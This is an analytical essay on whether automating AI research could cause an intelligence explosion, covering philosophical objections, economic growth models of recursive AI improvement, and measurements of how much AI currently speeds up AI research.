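Hanson thought economic growth had already sped up sharply with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and Yudkowsky understood him to expect the economy to double every month after the next such change. Their larger disagreement was about who would share in that growth. Hanson listed conditions that keep rivals close together, including information leaks and shared technical standards. Researchers can observe these conditions by measuring how quickly competitors copy an advance. The AI of 2026 doesn't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky always assumed that people would improve an AI until it could take over its own improvement, and people still choose what today's systems should improve.

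### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as the hypothesis requires. Doubling every two years would increase intelligence a thousandfold in twenty years, and many advocates expect faster growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

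Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Such a claim needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary one. Suppose some evidence is 50 times more likely to appear if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. Someone who initially gave the explosion a one in a thousand chance should raise that to just under 5%, while someone who started at one in ten should go to about 85%. Past acceleration is a poor reason to start with a high probability. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026.

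The best reply is that the starting probability depends on what an explosion is compared with. Yudkowsky argued that it would be odd for computer progress to stay merely exponential once the improving computers were doing the research. If so, a forecast of unchanged growth is also a surprising claim. No measurement can settle which comparison is right, though this dispute will matter less as direct evidence accumulates.

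Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Computer chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry hugely increased its research spending, as the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who is working on them.

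Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that research has diminishing returns but argues that feedback from better AI could outweigh them. A discovery does not create more human researchers, but if better AI means more and better artificial researchers, research effort could grow faster than the problems get harder. This is the most testable part of the dispute, and economists have tried to estimate which effect is stronger.

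Bottlenecks are a separate worry, because they can slow progress even when ideas are plentiful. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating electricity all take time, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argues that software improvements might not be enough by themselves, but that AI could also improve chip designs and eventually chip production. This is a good reply to the claim that chips rule out any explosion, but a poor defence of an explosion within weeks, since factories are among the slow things on Thorstad's list. Experiments can measure how much a fixed supply of computing slows research when researchers have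 plenty of ideas.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates dangerous heat. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits, but argues that evolution is unlikely to have stopped close to them and that foreseeable energy supplies should suffice for many generations of AI+. Thorstad's objection works only if the limits are fairly close to the human level, because growth that stopped far above it would still be an explosion. Physicists can calculate some ultimate limits on computation, but nobody knows how much intelligence a given amount of computation can support.

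### The problem of scale

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow absurdly fast.

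However, whether growth counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had pointed out in 2010 that if the explosion argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He proposed using only measures that fit people's ordinary sense of what "far more intelligent" means, which is reasonable but gives no exact scale.

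The same difficulty affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom's 2014 model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to

$$\frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much effort one more unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom supposed that optimisation power would rise in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to it. These assumptions give $a = 2$ in the earlier equation, which implies an explosion. As evidence that recalcitrance would fall, he cited the steady doubling of computer capacity, which he took to have required roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteen-fold, and that intelligence did not double when chip capacity did.

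The point about effort is correct but is not enough by itself to refute the model. With a doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors added in each doubling rose more than a millionfold, so the effort per added transistor still fell enormously. Thorstad's criticism succeeds only if intelligence grows much more slowly than the transistor count. He is probably right about that on any intuitive scale, but the answer depends partly on what "twice as intelligent" means, which can't be settled with better data on chips. Measuring something concrete, such as how many months a fixed research project takes, avoids much of the problem.

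### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, raised a different objection in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In the summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. A brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and he thinks the environment is now the bottleneck. Most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore achieve much less than Good imagined.

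Chollet also argued, as quoted in Mind Matters (2018), that a single human brain evidently cannot design an intelligence greater than itself, because none of the billions of human brains has done so. But failure so far does not show that something is impossible, and in 1900 nobody had built a working aeroplane either. The argument also covers only a person working alone. A large group of people sharing their knowledge, or a large group of machines, might succeed.

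Chollet says in an interview clip, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, that recursive self-improvement is real but typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His main example is science. This resembles Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, and the same measurements are relevant to both.

Yudkowsky wrote a direct response, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but his debate with Hanson already contained the most useful counterexample. People can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but they cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. The chimpanzee is surrounded by human culture and can use very little of it, so the quality of the brain matters a great deal, at least up to the human level. Chalmers also answered commentators who stressed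 bodies and culture, saying that engineers can give an AI a body and put it among other intelligent systems. His answer works for an argument that allows decades for each step, but less well for an explosion within weeks, because a machine that has to learn from the physical world must wait for results.

Chollet's denial that general intelligence exists is largely conceptual, but his claim that the environment limits what an intelligence can achieve can be tested. Researchers could give a stronger and a weaker AI the same tools, data and computing power, and measure how much more the stronger one achieves. If the difference kept shrinking as the systems improved, that would be good evidence that the environment had become the limit.

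### From a possible explosion to a forecast

None of these objections shows that an intelligence explosion is incoherent, and Thorstad says explicitly that he is not arguing it is physically impossible. The philosophical work is most useful for identifying what an explosion would need: gains that continue over many generations, an ability that contributes to its own improvement, and no essential step that stays slow.

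Chalmers's argument for an explosion does not establish when human-level AI will arrive. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. He based this on the history of AI and on how far everyone seemed to be from finding the right algorithms. His premises would be no weaker if human-level AI arrived much sooner than he expected.

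The argument also does not yield a probability. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon (2012) defended a "substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and, if it came, a "good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an explosion. The chance of both is 15% if those phrases mean 30% and 50%, but 72% if they mean 80% and 90%.

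## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Chalmers could not show that a 10% gain in intelligence brings a 10% gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Economists studying ordinary research address a similar problem by comparing how fast a technology improves with how fast the effort behind it grows. For AI, this comparison gives the returns to research effort, or $r$, which determines whether a growing workforce of artificial researchers would more than offset the rising difficulty of its work. Most models of this kind hold the supply of chips fixed, so they describe a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which only algorithms, data and code improve.

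### The growth model

Let $S$ be the quality of AI software. The usual measure is how little computing power the software needs to reach a given level of performance, so $S$ triples when new software does the old job with a third of the computing power. Let $L$ be the amount of research labour. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that AI researchers have since borrowed, $S$ grows at the rate

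$$g = k\,L^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

Here $k$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers help. At $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, but $\lambda$ should be lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly the work gets harder. At $\beta = 1$, the growth rate for a team of fixed size halves each time $S$ doubles.

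While people do the research, growth continues only if companies keep hiring. Full automation removes this limit. When software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so $L$ rises in proportion to $S$. Putting $S$ in place of $L$ gives

$$g \propto S^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta} = S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate therefore rises with $S$ if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, stays constant if they are equal and falls if $\lambda$ is smaller. Since $r = \lambda/\beta$, these cases correspond to $r$ above, at and below 1.

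Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that the first doubling of $S$ after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before it:

| $r$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |

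Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold, and they take about a decade or less even when $r$ is 0.8 and progress is slowing. When $r$ is 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take less than four years in total, so the equation makes $S$ infinite within that time. Physical limits would push $r$ below 1 before that happened, so the useful prediction is how much software improves before it reaches those limits.

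Substituting $S$ for $L$ is exactly right if $S$ measures how efficiently an AI system runs. If $S$ measures how efficiently developers can train a system of given ability, the extra efficiency goes into smarter researchers instead of more of them, and the modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. There may be no such number, because even an unlimited supply of mediocre researchers might never match one brilliant one.

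The AI workforce would also be very large from the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more computing power than current ones. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day, and models used about 500,000 tokens in research tests lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way.

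### Estimating r from past research

If software has improved at a steady rate, $L^{\lambda}$ must have grown at the same rate as $S^{\beta}$, so $r$ equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. This is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's 2025 report. They measured software progress with data such as the eighteen-fold fall from 2012 to 2017 in the computing power needed to run leading image-recognition systems, and research effort by the number of researchers in the field. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which would put $r$ above 1. They concluded that fully automated research could produce far more advanced AI within months, without more chips.

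Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the model to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of $r$ ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

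A count of papers is a crude measure of effort. Language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, but a count of papers on language leaves out the computer vision work that provided much of the inspiration for them. The measure of output is also crude because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field and had to assume that it was constant.

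They also tried a different measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. In continuous annual rates, computing power grew by 1.3 and staff by 0.85, while software efficiency grew by 1.1. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight, which is roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, yields

$$r = \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

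That is just on the other side of the threshold, so counting research effort differently is enough to change the forecast from accelerating progress to fading progress.

Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how fast an explosion would be. Averaged across the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling of $S$ takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, which take roughly 17 months:

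$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17$$

(The calculation rounds up to nine doublings.) At that point, software would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between $\lambda$ and $\beta$, but Ho and Whitfill trust only their ratio. They doubt that either exponent can be estimated reliably from existing data, and they call a $\lambda$ above 1 unrealistic because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Reducing both exponents until $\lambda$ is 1, with $r$ unchanged at 1.39, lengthens the 17 months to about 23, so the unrealistic $\lambda$ matters much less than the uncertainty about $r$. The calculation is also conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and ignores any jump when millions of artificial researchers begin work.

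Chan and colleagues give reasons why the true $r$ could be higher or lower than the estimates. Computing power and software improved together, so some of the apparent software progress may have come from more computing power, which would make the estimates too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, and counting these would raise $r$.

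### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that fields from agriculture to computer hardware show the diminishing returns Thorstad describes. The economists Garicano and Imas have found the same in AI. These findings show that $\beta$ is above zero, but an explosion requires only that $\beta$ be smaller than $\lambda$.

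In the chip industry, the eighteen-fold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites amounts to about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly 21 times over the same period, so $r$ was about 5. No explosion followed, because better chips gave the existing engineers better tools but did not supply the industry with more engineers. If AI can replace the researchers, diminishing returns are therefore a weaker objection to an AI explosion than they first appear.

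A more serious difficulty is that the growth model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In the model, an infinite $L$ would produce infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an infinite team of the best researchers could not do that in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and make some discoveries in sequence. Economists have tested the model mainly on inputs that grow by a few percent a year. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while an automated workforce might grow that much in months or years. Even if the model is right about the past, it could be badly wrong about growth at that speed.

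### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training and running models, so a larger workforce may have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. Economists express this as the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, $\sigma$. When computing power is short, extra labour can make up for it if $\sigma$ is above 1, but eventually stops helping if $\sigma$ is below 1.

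Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the condition for an explosion in each case. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the earlier condition still applies, and progress explodes if $r$ is above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a human team of fixed size could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

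They estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by buying much more of it per employee, they were probably using it in place of labour. This approach gave a $\sigma$ of 2.58, which would allow an explosion.

But leading models also grew, and researchers may learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without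 extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The analysis has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Because they lacked data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing, which made the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that this could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The study is more useful for showing that the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

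Forethought argued that better algorithms would relieve the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. This depends on small experiments remaining informative as the leading models grow. If researchers must test ideas at close to full scale, the shortage will remain, because companies will use the same algorithms to build more powerful models and the experiments will have to grow too. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, but nobody knows how far this extends.

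In the middle case, computing power and labour can partly substitute for each other. The simplest version gives them weights of two-thirds and one-third in determining effort, so doubling the workforce on the same chips raises effort by only about 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this cuts the effective value of $r$ to a third, which lowers their estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for an explosion.

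But even with a shortage of chips, software progress could accelerate greatly for a time. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula with $\sigma$ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. A year's progress at the present rate would then take about 12 days, so the limit offers little reassurance to anyone concerned about how quickly institutions must respond.

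Large computers may be necessary for using new algorithms as well as for finding them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that algorithmic progress in initial training was about 1.5-fold a year for small systems but 2.5-fold for the largest. If many improvements help only at larger scale, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon have algorithms it could not exploit. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have such computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that work at smaller scale.

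Better AI brings in revenue, which companies spend on more computing power and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the software loop because it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres.

### Tasks that resist automation

The growth model assumes full automation from the start, but people may still have to do some tasks for a long time. If those tasks are essential, they limit the whole process, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks.

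A process that is 90% automated can speed up at most tenfold, but that ceiling rises to a hundredfold at 99% automation and a thousandfold at 99.9%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, models this competition between bottlenecks and automation in both hardware and software. According to Chan and colleagues, it concludes that sufficiently fast automation in both areas could in principle trigger an explosion despite the bottlenecks. That conclusion depends heavily on the speed of automation, and there is little evidence about which tasks will take longest to automate.

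World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the bottleneck that arises as artificial workers become abundant. Each extra one adds less to output, so growth that depends on adding more of them trails off unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. It adds that if the feedback is only just strong enough to produce explosive growth, many decades may pass before the effect on output becomes obvious.

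Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total would fall by only half. Some components also have limited room for improvement. If the code that controls a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double that. AI will probably help most where a computer can check the result with little computation, as in making software run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, where the only real test may be an expensive training run.

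This raises the possibility of an explosion in a narrow set of abilities. AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, mathematics and code without getting much better at work whose quality is hard to check. The availability of data may contribute to this split. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In programming, a system can generate its own practice problems and learn from the solutions that work, but in biology it would often have to wait for laboratory results.

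### Long training runs and Ord's analysis

The growth equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if a slightly better algorithm immediately produced slightly better researchers. But a developer must first train the new system, which can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by training more efficiently or by improving an existing model, but it is unclear by how much.

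The philosopher Toby Ord examined the consequences of this delay. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. Let $T_n$ be the length of the $n$th generation. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite in a finite time only if it grows without bound and the total

$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$$

is finite, which requires generations to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least a week, or even a second, only finitely many of them fit into any period. However large the gain from each one, ability stays finite.

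Bostrom's scenario meets this condition if each cycle takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. The growth equation meets it when $r$ is above 1. Ord thinks real generations are very unlikely to become arbitrarily short. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, but they affect only a small part of what makes AI better. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

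Ord therefore expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while but never to head towards infinity. He finds it plausible that automation will first shorten the generations, raising the growth rate. Once generations cannot get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but constant growth rate until it approached some limit on ability. That rate could still be alarming. If generations shrank to a month at the shortest, and each made software 50% better, software would then become about 130 times better every year, compared with roughly three times in recent years.

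These results rule out the literal singularity in the equations, which hardly anyone expected, but a sharp acceleration remains quite possible. An $r$ above 1 today is some evidence that an explosion is coming, but not proof, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of ability that nobody has yet observed. Ord adds that AI progress would be dangerously fast even if automation made it ten times faster without any further acceleration, since a decade's worth of progress would then arrive every year.

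### How strong the loop is now

Another question is whether AI, which does not yet do all AI research, already contributes enough to make progress accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. A software-driven explosion would require this kind of acceleration.

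They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Each doubling of software quality adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that software quality and research effort have both been tripling every year, so $r$ is 1. At that value, research effort must double every time software quality doubles for the loop to sustain itself. Because each doubling of software quality adds about 4.5 points, each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

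To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported becoming about four times as productive with AI, which is a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only engineers' work, which is one of several inputs to research. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect of each additional point was probably growing.

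The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. One study they list estimates software progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling, $r$ would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But companies are quickly putting AI to work on their own research, so effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower $r$. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation where two of the nine work, they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

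The technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He links his estimate to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times stronger. The two positions are closer than they look, because the result depends heavily on how far one trusts the engineers' reports. If AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points, the model would give Naam's range.

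Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Both observations are consistent with AI currently contributing too little to its own improvement to cause such acceleration. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI research were fully automated, because AI would then do much more of the work. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

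### The assumption that divides the models

Nearly all these models agree that research gets harder, and most of their values for $r$ lie between 1 and 2. They differ much more over what better software does to research effort. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises total research effort by $\eta$%. Effort then grows as $S^{\eta}$, and the growth rate becomes

$$g \propto S^{\eta\lambda-\beta}$$

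Progress accelerates if $\eta r$ is above 1. The calculation by Chan and colleagues sets $\eta$ to 1, because it assumes full automation and leaves out any shortage of computing power. Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Assumption | Effect on research effort when software quality doubles | $r$ needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, ample computing power | Doubles | Above 1 |
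| AI's contribution since early 2025, taking engineers' reports at face value | Rises by about 48% | Above 1.8 |
| Full automation, fixed computing power with a two-thirds weight | Rises by about 26% | Above 3 |
| Full automation, fixed number of experiments that labour cannot replace | Eventually does not rise | No value is enough unless ideas get easier to find |

The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues is for research that people still largely direct, so it doesn't contradict a forecast about full automation. Chan and colleagues cite it and agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold. The cases that do assume full automation differ on whether millions of artificial researchers could make good progress without more chips. This is hard to settle with historical data because companies have always expanded their staff and computing power together.

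Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. Such a trial would be expensive, but companies could run a cheaper version with AI agents instead of people. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even cheaper substitute, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

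## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

The economic models depend on how much AI adds to research effort, which can't be estimated from data that predate automation. AI companies and outside researchers have tried to measure it more directly by counting the work AI does, testing models on tasks of known length, timing programmers with and without AI, asking staff how much AI helps them, and tracking how quickly new models improve. Only the last method measures the speed of progress, and the best data for it belong to one company.

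### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed published count is one of three measures introduced in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The count uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

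In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4. Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1%, and Mint reported less than 1% for February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. No area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5, where an AI would by itself identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. The company examined about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*. Outsiders cannot repeat the count without those records. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

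Even a perfect count would not measure how much faster the research goes. If every task took equally long and AI did 26% of them without any human work, the staff would finish the same work in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because people still have to supervise those tasks, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the others.

OpenAI's disclosures are less precise. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance, and that agents which run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which involve finding out what went wrong in a piece of research and which experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Such failures matter even when they are few, because a person who has to find the faults in an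 AI's experiment may lose much of the time the AI saved by running it.

AI has also become better at deciding which research to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. This ability could be especially valuable when computing power is scarce, because a company that chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips. People have been slower to hand over these decisions to AI than any other part of research.

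Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the then unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic published these unaudited figures days after filing to sell shares to the public.

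Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Writing code is also only part of a researcher's job. If it took up 40% of the working day and became eight times faster, the researcher would work only about 1.5 times as fast overall, and might spend some of the time saved waiting for experiments to finish.

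### The length of tasks AI can complete alone

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, which developed the measure, usually uses a success rate of 50%. It collects software and research tasks, times skilled people on them, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve through the results. A simple version is

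$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $k$ determines how steeply success falls. When $t$ equals $h$, the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, according to METR estimates reported in the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2 two months earlier. The horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, then doubled twice in the next six months. This suggests that growth has recently sped up, but the evidence comes from very few models, and estimates at this length are rough because the test contains few tasks that long.

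A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds on only half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, which is far too unreliable to replace a person for that long, although people often read the horizon that way. If $k$ were 1, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person 3 hours, and 98% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Failures matter less when they are easy to detect. A company can let a model try ten ways of speeding up a program and keep the fastest, but it can't easily pick the right one from ten theories about why a training run went wrong.

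Test tasks also need clear instructions and answers that take little effort to check, which makes the tasks easier for AI than much real work. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from recent trends and tentatively suggest that AI will be able to complete months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028.

The time horizon also does not measure how much AI speeds up the people who work with it. The news site The Decoder made the same point about a newer METR measure, the expenditure horizon, which compares the costs of AI agents and people. A model that cannot complete a project alone might still save the people working on it weeks, while a model that completes many projects might not speed up research if nobody needed them. Measuring the speedup properly would require an experiment that compares the same researchers with and without AI, which METR considers extremely valuable but hard to organise.

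### Trials and self-reports

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of their tasks, whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial chose at random which tasks allowed AI, so it is good evidence of how the tools affected those developers at that time. It is poor evidence about AI research in 2026, because the tools have improved enormously since then and the trial covered the maintenance of existing software. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed will probably remain relevant for longer, since people who felt faster while working more slowly might also misjudge the size of a real gain.

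METR ran another trial in late 2025, but it thinks the choice of tasks makes both trials hard to interpret. People use AI to do work they would otherwise have skipped. Including this work in a trial will overstate the benefit of AI, but excluding it may miss some of the benefit. These trials are also becoming more expensive, because the extra time participants need to do the same tasks without AI keeps growing.

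Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, about how much AI helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that might have taken days to build by hand. The speed-up is huge, but the dashboard adds little to the project. Value is closer to what matters for AI progress, but it is harder to estimate.

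The answers may still be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven participants claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of recipients responded to METR's emails.

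Anthropic employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model in October 2026 said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This was double the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company equally. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

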